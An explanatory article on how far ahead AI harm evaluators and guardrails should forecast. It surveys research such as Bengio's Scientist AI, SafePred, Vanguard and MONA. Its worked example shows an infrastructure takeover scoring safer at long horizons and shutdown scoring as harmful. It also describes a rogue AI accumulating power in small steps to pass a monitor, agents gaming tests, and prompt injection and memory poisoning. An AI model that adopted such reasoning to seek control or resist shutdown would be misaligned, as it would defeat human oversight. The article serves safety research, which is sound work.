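# How far ahead a harm-predicting AI safety evaluator should look

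## What a harm evaluator is and what its horizon means

A harm evaluator is a system that estimates the probability that a proposed action will lead to a specified harm. Several designs for safer artificial intelligence place one between an AI agent, which is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, and the world the agent acts on. The evaluator assesses each action the agent proposes, and a rule is applied to the estimate, usually one that blocks the action if the probability is too high.

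Such an estimate needs a time limit. Wait long enough and some disaster will follow almost anything, so "the probability of harm" has no definite value until someone decides whether harm counts tomorrow, within ten years or within a century. The quantity to estimate is therefore

P(harm within T | action, context),

the chance of harm within a time T, given the action and the known facts of the situation. T is the evaluation horizon. Researchers disagree about how long it should be, and the choice matters, because a change in T alone can reverse which of two plans looks safer.

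### How the arrangement works

A formal version comes from a group around Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, treat harm as a yes-or-no variable H. In their simplest illustration the world is in a state s, the agent is considering an action a, and a theory of how the world works, written τ, gives the probability of each possible next state s′. The evaluator multiplies the probability of each next state by the chance that this state is harmful, and adds up the products:

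P(H = 1 | s, a) = Σ P_τ(s′ | s, a) × P(H = 1 | s′).

If the result exceeds a threshold, the system declines the action. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the authors search for a cautious one that predicts a lot of harm while still fitting the data. They compare this to consulting a committee of wise advisers, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Listening to the most worried member gives a safe upper bound on the risk, and weighing each member's theory by the evidence for it keeps a far-fetched worry from deciding every case.

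The sum contains no T because the illustration counts harm only in the state directly after the action, so its evaluation horizon is one step. The mathematics doesn't require this, since the paper allows the harm probability to be any function of the theory, the situation and the data. A designer could replace the harmful next state with "a harmful state within ten years", but the probability would be much harder to estimate.

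Developers already test AI systems before release, but Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes such tests as spot checks. They can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because real use may differ from the test, or the system may recognize the test and behave well only while it lasts. An evaluator that runs when the AI is about to act would judge the case at hand. Bengio also lists what such an evaluator still lacks, including ways to avoid massively overestimating harm and to keep the agent from learning loopholes in the estimator.

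Engineers have meanwhile built more modest guardrails on the same pattern for agents that operate phones and computers, and these count time in steps. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents on mobile devices, gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, lets the action run if the score is at or below a calibrated threshold, and counts harm separately for each step. *G-CARB* (2026) counts harm over the whole run of executed actions, because some harms only exist across steps. For example, an outgoing message counts as a data leak if it carries data from an earlier private read. *G-CARB* still counts a harm if it is later repaired. *DreamGuard* (2026) includes a measure of advance warning, which is the number of steps between the guardrail's first intervention and the first hazardous step.

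*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail with two horizons. A language model receives the current screen, the candidate action, the task, a set of safety policies and the recent history. It writes one prediction about the next screen and another about the action's effect on the rest of the task. A fixed rule then computes a risk score from the policies that the predicted outcomes would violate, and the guardrail allows only actions that score at or below a threshold. The motivating example was an agent that got a project running by changing the system's Python version, but broke other software that depended on the old version. Chen and colleagues used a written summary of the later effects rather than a step-by-step simulation because they consider long simulations unreliable. "Long-term" here means the rest of a computer task, so success at that range is fairly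 weak evidence that forecasts over decades would work.

### Why the forecaster is a separate system

Designers want a harm evaluator that has a planning agent's foresight but not its goal. An agent that can plan ten years ahead can presumably forecast ten years ahead, so a designer could ask it how risky its plan is. But the plan serves the agent's goal, and a low harm estimate makes the plan more likely to be approved.

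Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, break agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). They claim that the dangers of losing control over an AI arise only when it has all three. Foresight is part of intelligence. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier that only learns to fit its data has no preference among outcomes. They propose a forecaster, called a Scientist AI, that also lacks such preferences and could be used as a guardrail on agents. It would estimate whether an action could plausibly cause harm, "either in the short-term or the long-term", and a rule would reject the action if the risk were too high. They add that the guardrail must be at least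 as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent will find ways around it.

Even accuracy can become a goal for a forecaster. A system that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions would have a reason to make the world more predictable. To prevent this, the 2025 proposal fixes the training objective in advance and cuts it off from real-world interaction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a formal requirement. The predictor may answer questions about the consequences of actions, including its own answers, but training may never favor one version of the predictor over another because of its answers' effects. Program code around the predictor handles any choices, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

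This design has not yet been built. The proof that training rarely yields a dangerous predictor rests on assumptions that the authors support with informal argument, and it doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A fifty-year forecast will nearly always lack data, so the proof is least useful for the longest horizons.

### Three horizons that are easy to confuse

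The evaluation horizon is how far into the future the evaluator counts harm when it judges an action. It differs from the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the acting AI looks when it chooses what to do. The feedback horizon is how long after an output its consequences can still affect the training of the system that produced it.

All three differ in a training method from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) modifies ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize the sum of its current and later rewards. In one test case, an agent writes tests for a piece of code and then writes the code, which must pass those tests. If the test-writing step is also rewarded when the code passes, the agent can learn to write tests so easy that any code will pass. Under MONA, later events don't change the reward for a step, which consists of what the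 step earns immediately plus an overseer's opinion of how much it improves later prospects.

So the overseer considers effects well past the current step, but the feedback horizon ends with that step. The agent's planning horizon is separate from both. Farquhar and colleagues note that agents trained this way can still follow strategies over many steps, much as language models trained to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time still produce coherent paragraphs. The overseer in MONA judges usefulness rather than harm, but a harm evaluator could keep these horizons separate in the same way.

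"Myopic" means giving no weight to anything after the current step or episode. An episode is the bounded period over which harm or reward is counted before the count starts again. The word causes much of the confusion because calling a whole system myopic doesn't specify whether the evaluator, the agent or the training has the short horizon. MONA, for example, combines myopic training with far-sighted approval.

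### Cut-offs and discounting

There are two common ways to limit T. A hard cut-off counts harm before the limit in full and ignores harm after it. Discounting gives harm t years away the weight g^t, where g is between 0 and 1, so the weight shrinks with time but never reaches zero. The weights 1 + g + g² + … add up to 1/(1 − g), so people speak of an effective length of about 1/(1 − g), which is ten years at g = 0.9. At g = 0, only the present step has weight, which is the myopic case.

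A discounted horizon of ten years is quite different from a cut-off at ten years. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the sum of the weights from year t onward as g^t/(1 − g). For g = 0.9 and t = 10, this is about 3.5, out of a total of 10. Roughly 35% of the weight therefore lies beyond the tenth year, and the cut-off would have to be at 29 years to include 95% of the total.

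Discounting still involves choosing a horizon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning, points out that the choice of g fixes an effective horizon, and that for every such horizon some task needs a longer one. Discounting does have the advantage of consistency, because an agent that follows it won't abandon its own plan just because time has passed. A cut-off that moves forward with the calendar lacks this property. An evaluator that always counts the next four years will pass a plan whose only failure comes in year 5, but a year later it will count that failure, even with no new information.

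Predictions with different cut-offs can show when harm is likely to happen, which a single discounted total cannot. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) describes this advantage for rewards. An agent that predicts the total reward over one step, two steps, three steps and so on can subtract each prediction from the next to find when a reward is expected. Similarly, the chance of disaster within five years minus the chance within four is the chance that it happens in the fifth year.

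### What the rule does with the estimate

A veto uses the harm estimate only to reject actions whose estimated harm is above a threshold. A harm score uses the estimate to rank actions or to reward an agent. A baseline is the course of events, often inaction, against which the evaluator measures an action's harm.

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues uses abstention as its baseline. The guardrail compares the predicted log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer, and withholds it when the increase reaches the threshold. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative option, and say that cases where abstention itself carries risk need a separate analysis. Those cases get harder to ignore over long periods, because the risk of doing nothing accumulates too.

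### A running example

The following case is invented, and its numbers come from no real system. A region faces a background risk of disaster of 1% a year. An agent can propose one of these plans:

- Plan A does ordinary work and adds no risk, so inaction scores the same.
- Plan B is a shortcut with a hidden flaw, which has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in year 5.
- Plan C takes control of regional infrastructure. The takeover carries an immediate 5% risk of disaster, and afterwards the background risk falls to 0.2% a year.

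The table gives the chance of at least one disaster within each window, assuming the evaluator forecasts every figure correctly.

| Evaluation horizon (hard cut-off) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| 6 years | 5.9% | 24.7% | 6.1% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 27.6% | 6.9% |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 51.6% | 14.0% |

Under plan C, the region gets through the takeover with probability 0.95 and then through each year with probability 0.998. The probability of getting through ten such years is 0.998^10 = 0.980, so the chance of no disaster by year ten is 0.95 × 0.980 = 0.931, and the chance of disaster is 6.9%. The other entries are calculated the same way, except that plan B's chance of no disaster includes an extra factor of 0.8 from year 5 on.

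At one year, and at any other cut-off before year 5, A and B have identical scores, so the evaluator would have no reason to prefer ordinary work to a shortcut with a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster. At six years, B is clearly the worst plan. C overtakes A during the seventh year and has the best score by year ten. At fifty years, C's risk is just over a third of the risk from inaction.

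Plan C is equally dangerous at the start in every row. Its rank improves only because background risk falls, and that risk falls because the agent controls the region's infrastructure. This is capacity building, which means acquiring resources, access or control that would help prevent later harm and would also serve other ends. The table includes the harm prevented but not those other ends.

With these numbers, a six-year window does well only by luck, since it exposes B's flaw and still ranks A ahead of C. If the flaw appeared in year 8, no hard cut-off could do both, because any window long enough to include the failure would rank C first.

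Discounting reduces the conflict. With g = 0.75, the effective length is four years. Each year's chance of a first disaster is weighted by g^t, while the takeover risk keeps its full weight. The weighted totals, which are no longer plain probabilities, are 2.9% for A, 7.3% for B and 5.6% for C. A hard cut-off at four years would have given A and B 3.9% each. Discounting therefore counts B's failure, which comes just after the four-year mark, without giving C the lowest total. At g = 0.9, however, C has the lowest total again, with 6.7% against 8.3% for A. And if B's failure came in year 20, its weight at g = 0.75 would be about 0.3%, and the gap between A and B would be far smaller than the error in any real forecast.

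This conflict has led to three views on the right horizon. The first is that the evaluator should count harm for as long as the action can still cause it, because a shorter window would allow plans like B. The second is that it should count harm only over a short period, so that no plan scores better by gathering the power to avert distant disasters, as C does. The third, which builds on designs like the disinterested predictor of Bengio and colleagues, is that the evaluator may forecast as far ahead as it can, provided that distant outcomes never reward the evaluator or the agent.

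## The case for looking far ahead: harm that arrives late

The main argument for a long evaluation horizon is that a disaster in eight years hurts people as much as one tomorrow, but an evaluator that ignores harm after five years will approve the action that causes it.

Bengio and colleagues come close to endorsing a long horizon in their 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI. They want it to assess the possible long-term harm of even narrow systems, such as the software that steers a self-driving car, and to reject risky decisions. Because a rule against causing harm has several plausible meanings, the Scientist AI represents all of them and estimates the probability that an agent's output would violate at least one.

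They defend this caution with the precautionary principle, under which people should evaluate a risk carefully before taking it if the harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. Distant harm often fits that description. But they also list restricting an agent to short-horizon plans as one way to make it safer, so under their proposal an evaluator could look decades ahead while the agent it guards looks only a few days ahead.

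Their account of the guardrail gives no number of years to look ahead and no method for choosing one. The number of years also affects the threshold. In the example of the region with a 1% yearly risk of disaster, ordinary work (plan A) has a 39.5% chance of disaster within fifty years, so any sensible threshold on the total probability would forbid it. The evaluator would have to measure the increase over inaction instead. For plan B, the shortcut with the hidden flaw, that increase is 18 percentage points at ten years but only 12 at fifty, because a disaster is more likely to happen anyway over fifty years.

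### How harm comes to be late

Some effects take time to show. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that clears old log files from a computer. Nothing breaks, but the records are gone when an auditor later needs them. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a computer on which someone has set up a game-engine lighting tool that depends on the current graphics driver. An agent plans to install a newer driver to train a machine-learning model. The update would help with the training but break the lighting tool, and the owner might not notice until they next opened the game project.

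Other harms build up from effects that are too small to matter on their own. Bengio and colleagues mention the current mass extinction of species, which human activity is causing although nobody intended it. An agent that takes a thousand actions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of disaster, has a 9.5% chance of causing at least one. To catch this kind of harm, an evaluator has to look far ahead and also forecast the agent's later actions and judge them together. If it considers each action alone, it will score each one at 0.01% however far ahead it looks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a move toward judging sequences of actions.

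A harmless step can also make a harmful one possible. Xiong and colleagues list memory poisoning as a risk, in which an agent stores some content from a malicious web page or file and that content corrupts a later decision. For instance, if the agent saves a false account number, no harm follows until it makes a payment.

Some harm depends on how other people respond to a decision. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol that began in 1920, as a decision whose effects cascaded in ways that weren't immediately apparent. Many drinkers turned to illegal sellers, which enriched criminal gangs. An evaluator that modeled only the direct effects of a ban would miss that harm even if it looked a century ahead.

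Even an evaluator that runs before every action can miss a delayed harm if it looks only a short way ahead. It can still prevent the harm from the poisoned memory by blocking the payment. With the deleted logs, however, the agent has no pending action to block by the time the audit is near, and nobody can recover the records. The evaluator therefore needs to look at least as far ahead as the gap between the last chance to prevent a harm and the harm itself. For a bad payment, this may be seconds. Bengio and colleagues describe a case with a much longer gap, in which an AI secretly prepares and releases a contagious virus. Even with help from friendly AI systems, people might need months or years to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and many could die in the meantime.

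A long horizon matters most for actions that people can't undo. Many other actions can be undone, but only with difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' example of the changed Python version, the owner can reinstall the system, but the repair takes a lot of work.

### Power that grows slowly

An agent's gradual accumulation of power is also a delayed harm, and Bengio and colleagues consider it the most serious one. In their sketch, a rogue superintelligent AI might plan carefully, acquire resources and skills, gain influence through bribery, hacking or the manipulation of public opinion, and only then disempower humanity. While it was weaker than its human operators, it would have reason to behave well, because an open attempt would probably fail and lead to a shutdown. They expect any plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and take a long time, so an evaluator that looked only at the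 next few steps would see ordinary purchases, ordinary conversations and good behavior.

The running example shows how such a plan could pass evaluation. Plan C scores worst in a one-year window because its takeover of the infrastructure adds the full 5% risk at once. Suppose instead that the agent takes control in fifty small steps, each with a 0.1% risk. The total added risk is still about 5%, but in a one-year window each step scores 1.1%, against 1.0% for doing nothing. A threshold of 2% would block the sudden takeover but allow every step of the gradual one.

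With a longer window, an evaluator could forecast where the steps lead and count what the agent might do with its control afterwards. The original figures for plan C exclude this later risk. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of using its control disastrously, the ten-year risk of plan C rises from 6.9% to 15.8%, compared with 9.6% for plan A, and C is worse than A at every horizon. If the chance is 0.5% a year, however, C becomes less risky than A in the seventeenth year. A long horizon protects against slow accumulation only if the evaluator doesn't underestimate later misuse. Otherwise, the evaluator can credit the agent with the disasters its power averts, which is the main objection of those who prefer a short horizon.

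Some long forecasts of misuse may be easier than they look, because an evaluator might be able to tell that an agent is gaining a position from which nobody could stop it, without knowing what the agent would do next. Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to a game against a chess program that plays better than any human. The human can predict that the program will win without predicting its moves, even though the paper calls it futile to try to anticipate exactly how a superintelligent AI would escape control. Such a judgment still doesn't supply the yearly percentages that the calculation above needs.

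### Guards that forecast the rest of a task

Researchers have tested forecasting guards on harm that arrives within a single computer task, and on social effects that a language model simulates. Neither kind of test checks a warning against real harm years later, though both help answer the more basic question of whether forecasting improves a guard's decisions.

Chen and colleagues compare their guardrail, *SafePred*, with what they call reactive guardrails, which judge an action using only the present state. If none of the agent's candidate actions passes, *SafePred* returns an explanation of the predicted risks, and the agent revises its plan and tries again. Chen and colleagues report a safety score above 97.6% on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and task performance up to 21.4% better than with reactive guardrails.

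The second figure is weaker evidence for foresight than it seems. It comes from WASP, a benchmark for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in content the agent will read), and Chen and colleagues classify all the attacks in WASP as short-term risks. The improvement may come more from the explanations, which let an agent find a safe way to finish its task, than from predicting distant harm.

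*JANUS* isolates the effect of forecasting more directly. Xiong and colleagues trained a guard to read the beginning of a task, forecast the rest, and then decide whether the agent should continue. They needed many examples of tasks that go wrong, and they simulated these because running them on real computers would have put files and accounts at risk. One group of language models wrote each scenario, including the user's request, the available tools and the criterion for a safe result. Another model acted as the agent, a simulator made up the result of each tool call, and a reviewing model rejected runs that didn't fit the intended scenario.

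The risks came from three sources. In some scenarios, the user asked for something harmful, often disguised as routine business. In others, the harmful instructions came from a file, an email or a tool's output. In the rest, nobody intended harm, but the agent overlooked a dependency, made a false assumption or did more than the user had asked for.

Xiong and colleagues then cut each run at important decision points. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, labeled the part before each cut and summarized what came after it. This produced 75,180 training examples, of which 34,100 were labeled "safe", 18,665 "unsafe" and 22,415 "potentially unsafe". The labels record one model's judgment of simulated events, so the guard could learn any systematic errors GPT-5.5 made.

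The guard itself started as Qwen3-8B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each unfinished run it wrote eight forecasts, and for each forecast it gave eight verdicts. A verdict earned reward mainly for matching the label. The reward for a forecast had two equal parts:

forecast reward = ½ × similarity to the recorded continuation + ½ × average reward of the verdicts based on it.

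The second part matters because a forecast can be mostly accurate and still omit the one event that makes the task dangerous. Such a forecast tends to produce wrong verdicts, so it scores lower. In use, the guard writes one forecast and one verdict before each step, and only an "unsafe" verdict stops the agent. The guard's veto therefore depends on a label rather than a probability of harm.

Xiong and colleagues tested the finished guard, which they named Vanguard, on four benchmarks with a larger Qwen model as the agent. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, and Agent-SafetyBench covers a broad range of unsafe tool use. AgentLAB uses attacks that unfold over many turns, half of which chain tools and half of which poison the agent's memory. LPS-Bench tests planning for computer tasks where the danger may come from delayed consequences and the original request may be innocent. The table gives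 the share of dangerous cases that ended in the unsafe outcome, which is called the attack success rate even though some of these cases have no attacker.

| Benchmark | No guard | Best other defense | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

Vanguard has the lowest rate everywhere, but its lead is under one percentage point on AgentDojo and almost 25 points on LPS-Bench. One would expect this pattern if forecasting helps mostly with late harm. The next-best defense on LPS-Bench was Qwen3-8B without the special training, so Vanguard's lead there also measures how much the training added to the same model.

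Only part of that improvement came from forecasting. When Xiong and colleagues left the forecasting task out of the training, the rate on LPS-Bench was 21.1%. Practice at giving verdicts therefore lowered the rate roughly from 32.3% to 21.1%, and forecasting lowered it further to 7.5%. A guard that had learned to forecast but gave its verdicts without first writing a forecast had a rate of 16.3%, so most of the benefit of forecasting depended on writing the forecast before the verdict.

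In another test, the guard received a summary of what actually happened next instead of its own forecast. Its rate on LPS-Bench fell only to 5.3%, so better foresight could have removed about two more percentage points. In the remaining cases, the guard failed to prevent the harm despite having accurate information about the future.

Forecasting also reduced false alarms. With Vanguard, the agent completed 68.0% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, the same share as with no guard. When Vanguard was trained without the forecasting task, the agent completed only 52.6%. A step that looks suspicious by itself can be part of a harmless plan, and a guard that predicts where the plan leads has less reason to stop it. This supports the case for long horizons, since people often assume that an evaluator that looks further ahead will block more actions.

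However, bad forecasting can be worse than none. In one variant, Xiong and colleagues trained the two tasks separately, so the verdicts did not affect which forecasts earned reward. On LPS-Bench this guard had a rate of 48.4%, worse than both the guard with no forecasting task and the untrained Qwen3-8B. The balance between the two parts of the reward also mattered. With three quarters of the forecast reward tied to the verdicts, the average attack success rate over three benchmarks fell from 7.2% to 3.4%, but the agent completed only 46.4% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks.

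The most relevant results for choosing a horizon come from tests that gave the guard, Vanguard, only the first part of a task. On LPS-Bench, 49.8% of dangerous cases still ended badly when Vanguard had the first quarter of the task, compared with 27.9% at half, 15.1% at three quarters and 7.5% with the full record. Even with only the first quarter, Vanguard improved on the unguarded agent. Xiong and colleagues explain that planning risks often become visible only with later context.

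Another guard, Qwen3Guard, did better than Vanguard on this benchmark at the first quarter, with a rate of 33.2%. Strangely, its rate rose to about 50% when it received more of the task. Xiong and colleagues trained each version of their guard only once and ran each evaluation once, so chance may account for some of these differences. The decline in Vanguard's performance with distance is harder to attribute to chance, because its rate was also highest at the first quarter on the two other benchmarks they tested this way, at 14.1% on AgentDojo and 20.0% on AgentLAB.

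This supports the claim that forecasting helps a guard within a task, and helps more as the dangerous step approaches, but not the broader claim that a guard should look as far ahead as possible. If the harm becomes unavoidable early on, the guard has to decide when its forecasts are least accurate. The guard can also use only a limited amount of the past. Xiong and colleagues cut the record it received to 6,000 characters, or about a thousand words of English, which could easily leave out a dependency from much earlier in a long project.

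### Simulated effects on society

*Beyond Reactive Safety* looks much further ahead. Sun and colleagues wanted language models to consider what would happen if people followed their advice, so they used a second model to simulate the consequences. The second model starts from the user's question and the proposed answer and lists events that could follow. It then lists what could follow each of those, continuing until it reaches a maximum depth or all the latest events seem unlikely. Each event has a likelihood and a severity, both rated low, medium or high, and a label for whether it would happen within days, months or years.

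The system keeps the events that rank highest on likelihood and severity, identifies the groups of people they would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities, and describes how each group would fare. The original model then rewrites its answer in light of these descriptions. Sun and colleagues point out that the simulating model doesn't need good values for this job, because it only has to predict which events tend to follow from others. The number of events grows very quickly with each round. If every event leads to four others, the fifth round alone produces 1,024 events, so the system would have to drop unlikely branches early to keep the computation manageable.

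The test for late harm uses 100 scenarios in which the user's request contains nothing openly harmful but acting on the answer could lead to harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the scenarios, which cover areas such as education, work, relationships and community life, and human annotators checked them. The method improved the detection of indirect harm by over 20%. But the labels are judgments rather than observed outcomes. A language model proposed long-term consequences for each scenario, and the annotators decided whether the reasoning led to a harm that common sense would recognize. The test therefore favors a method that also asks a language model for long-term consequences, whether or not those consequences would occur.

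Sun and colleagues also compared answers on three existing safety benchmarks, using 100 samples from each. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged which of two answers was safer or declared a tie. On average, the new method won more than 70% of the comparisons. In the main experiment, it won at least 92% on AdvBench, whose requests are short and openly harmful, but 52% to 61% on WildGuardMix, where users hide harmful requests inside long stories. Neither benchmark was designed for delayed harm, so these wins mostly show that thinking about consequences makes a model more careful in general.

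Sun and colleagues tested a model on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which became public in 2015. Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that recognized an emissions test and temporarily reduced the exhaust. They described such a plan to the model without names or dates, as if an engineer were asking for help before the scandal. The model first explained how to build the software. After the simulation predicted investigations and public outcry, the model advised strongly against building it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to checking predictions against harm that took years to emerge. But it is a single, famous case, and even without the names, the model may have recalled the outcome from its training data instead of predicting it.

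In another case, the forecast was reasonable but the answer was still poor. A user who planned to rob a convenience store asked how long his cousin, the driver, should wait outside. The simulation identified the people the robbery would hurt. The rewritten answer urged the user to reconsider, but then recommended that the cousin wait as briefly as possible. Better forecasting can't fix this mistake, just as it can't fix the Vanguard failures that remained when the guard was given the true future.

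Sun and colleagues sorted the errors in the simulated chains of events and found that 71.6% were causal errors, in which one event didn't plausibly lead to the next. Only 5.4% were timing errors. They also acknowledge that the simulation doesn't model the uncertainty of a whole chain, which matters more as the chain extends further ahead. If a "medium" likelihood means 50%, a chain of five such events has about a 3% chance of happening, even though each step looks reasonable.

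## The case for a short horizon: no credit for building capacity

A plan for taking control can score best under a correct fifty-year forecast, as can Plan C in the running example, which takes over a region's infrastructure. This is a reason to keep the evaluation horizon short even if every long-range forecast were accurate.

### From preventing harm to acquiring power

Much of the harm that will happen in the next fifty years has nothing to do with any particular AI agent. An evaluator that estimates the probability of disaster in a region within that time has to include the floods, epidemics, wars and industrial accidents that may happen whatever the agent does today.

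Resources and control help an agent prevent harm. An agent with money can pay for flood defenses, and one that runs the power grid can stop other people from mismanaging it. Carrying out a plan to acquire money or control therefore tends to lower the long-run probability of disaster, and if the evaluator uses that probability as its harm score, the agent gets a better score. Acquiring control does most of its harm at the start, while the prevented harm keeps adding up, so the plan scores better as the horizon gets longer.

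The same reasoning makes it look harmful to switch the agent off. Once plan C is in place, the region's risk stays at 0.2% a year only while the agent keeps running the infrastructure. If people shut the agent down and the risk returns to 1% a year, the chance of disaster rises from 2.0% to 9.6% within ten years, and from 9.5% to 39.5% within fifty. On these figures, an evaluator judging the action "comply with the shutdown order" would correctly report a large increase in harm.

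This argument holds even if the agent doesn't want power for its own sake. Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any objective, so a sufficiently capable system will tend to seek them. Researchers call such aims convergent instrumental goals. The same reasoning applies to preventing harm, and the paper's ban on rewarding the predictor for its effects covers even a preference for outcomes without the harm.

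*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a small example in which a robot gains power as a by-product of trying to increase a human's power. The robot can open a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls a separate aspect of the world. The human can't open boxes and can use only some of the switches. Suppose a box holds ten switches and the human can use three. The robot hands over those three and goes straight to the next box, because handing over the other seven would take time and add nothing to the human's power. It keeps the seven and soon controls more of the world than the human does.

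The robot doesn't use its own switches if doing so would only cause delay, but it uses them if the next box won't open otherwise. If later boxes hold increasingly destructive switches, the robot eventually has no reason to open another, though a robot that chooses with some randomness may still open one more.

The argument depends on the evaluator counting harm from every cause. Measuring harm against inaction doesn't change how the plans compare, because it subtracts the same amount from each. At ten years, C is 2.7 percentage points better than A either way. If the evaluator counted only disasters that the agent's own actions caused, C would score 5% at every horizon and A would score zero. But the evaluator would then have to decide who caused each disaster, which is often unclear. For example, an agent that runs a dam and skips a repair has arguably caused the resulting flood.

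### When the takeover starts to look safer

Let c be the immediate risk of the takeover (5% in the example), h₁ the yearly risk without it (1%) and h₂ the yearly risk after it (0.2%). Under plan A, the region avoids disaster for T years with probability (1 − h₁)^T. Under plan C, that probability is (1 − c)(1 − h₂)^T. Comparing them shows that C has the lower risk when

T > ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln((1 − h₂)/(1 − h₁)).

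With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.0513/0.00805, or about 6.4 years. For small risks, c/(h₁ − h₂) is a close approximation, here 5% divided by 0.8% a year, or 6.25 years. This is like the payback time for home insulation, the number of years before it saves as much on heating as it cost to install.

Plan B, the shortcut with the hidden flaw, fails in year 5, so Plan A has the lowest risk at any cut-off from 5 to about 6.4 years. At five years, the risks are 4.9% for A, 5.9% for C and 23.9% for B. A designer who knew these numbers could pick a cut-off in that range, but a modest change in the numbers would shift or eliminate the range.

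| Case | C overtakes A after | Cut-offs that put A ahead of both B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 6.4 years | 5 to 6.4 years |
| Takeover risk of 1% | 1.2 years | none |
| Takeover risk of 0.1% | 45 days | none |
| Yearly risk of 0.6% after the takeover | 12.7 years | 5 to 12.7 years |
| Three-year delay before the risk falls | 9.4 years | 5 to 9.4 years |

The last two rows reflect a caveat in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Extra options can't lower the best result an agent can expect if acquiring them takes no time or resources and leaves its existing options unchanged, because the agent can ignore them. But acquiring resources in the real world takes time and changes the environment, and other people may respond in ways that make the resources less valuable. In the formula, these effects appear as a higher takeover risk, a higher risk afterwards or a delay. If resistance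 to the takeover pushed the later risk above 1% a year, C would never overtake A.

More capable agents would tend to move the numbers the other way, because an agent that is better at taking over infrastructure will presumably do it with less risk of disaster. At a takeover risk of 1%, no cut-off works any longer, because by the time the window is long enough to include B's failure, C has been in the lead for almost four years.

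If the takeover risk is zero, C scores better at every horizon. So a short horizon removes the credit for building capacity only when acquiring it looks dangerous enough at the start. Seizing a power grid looks that dangerous, but buying computers or collecting passwords may not.

Shutdown is a similar case, since keeping control has no initial downside for an agent that already has it. In a one-year window, the risk is 0.2% if the agent stays on and 1.0% if people switch it off. Shortening the horizon from fifty years to one reduces the apparent harm of a shutdown from 30 percentage points to 0.8. That may be small enough to pass a threshold, but staying on still scores better. It would be safer to exempt shutdown orders from the evaluation.

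Discounting gives a similar picture with softer edges. With the same weights as before, the totals are

A: g·h₁ / (1 − g(1 − h₁))

C: c + (1 − c) × g·h₂ / (1 − g(1 − h₂)).

At g = 0.8, A scores 3.8% and C scores 5.8%, so ordinary work ranks ahead of the takeover. The order reverses at about g = 0.87, an effective length of nearly eight years, so the takeover ranks ahead at g = 0.9.

Discounting can also produce the right order in the case where no cut-off does. With a takeover risk of 1% and g = 0.5, the totals are 1.0% for A, 1.2% for C and 1.6% for B, because B's failure in year 5 still has a weight of about 3%. But the gap between ordinary work and a takeover is only 0.2 percentage points, which leaves almost no room for error in the forecasts.

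### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A single invented example can't show that far-sighted agents generally seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to prove something closer to that general claim. It uses a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward. The agent's actions determine the chances of moving from one state to another. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which plays the same role in its planning as g does in the evaluator's totals. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields the highest discounted total, and Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

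They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they take the best total V* that the agent could earn from there under a reward function R, subtract the reward for s itself, and average over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The subtraction is there because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

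In their main example, an agent stands at a junction and can enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, with no way back. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random draw. The right room has two states and the agent can stay in either, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

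The left room also has a pair of states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must leave the other after one step. The state where it can stay has a power of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). For an agent that considers only the next step, this is 2/3, the same as in the right room, because the agent can move to whichever state is better. As γ approaches 1, the power falls to 7/12, because later steps count for more and the agent can be in the better state only every other step if that is the one it has to leave. So the extra freedom in the right room increases power only for an agent that looks more than one step ahead.

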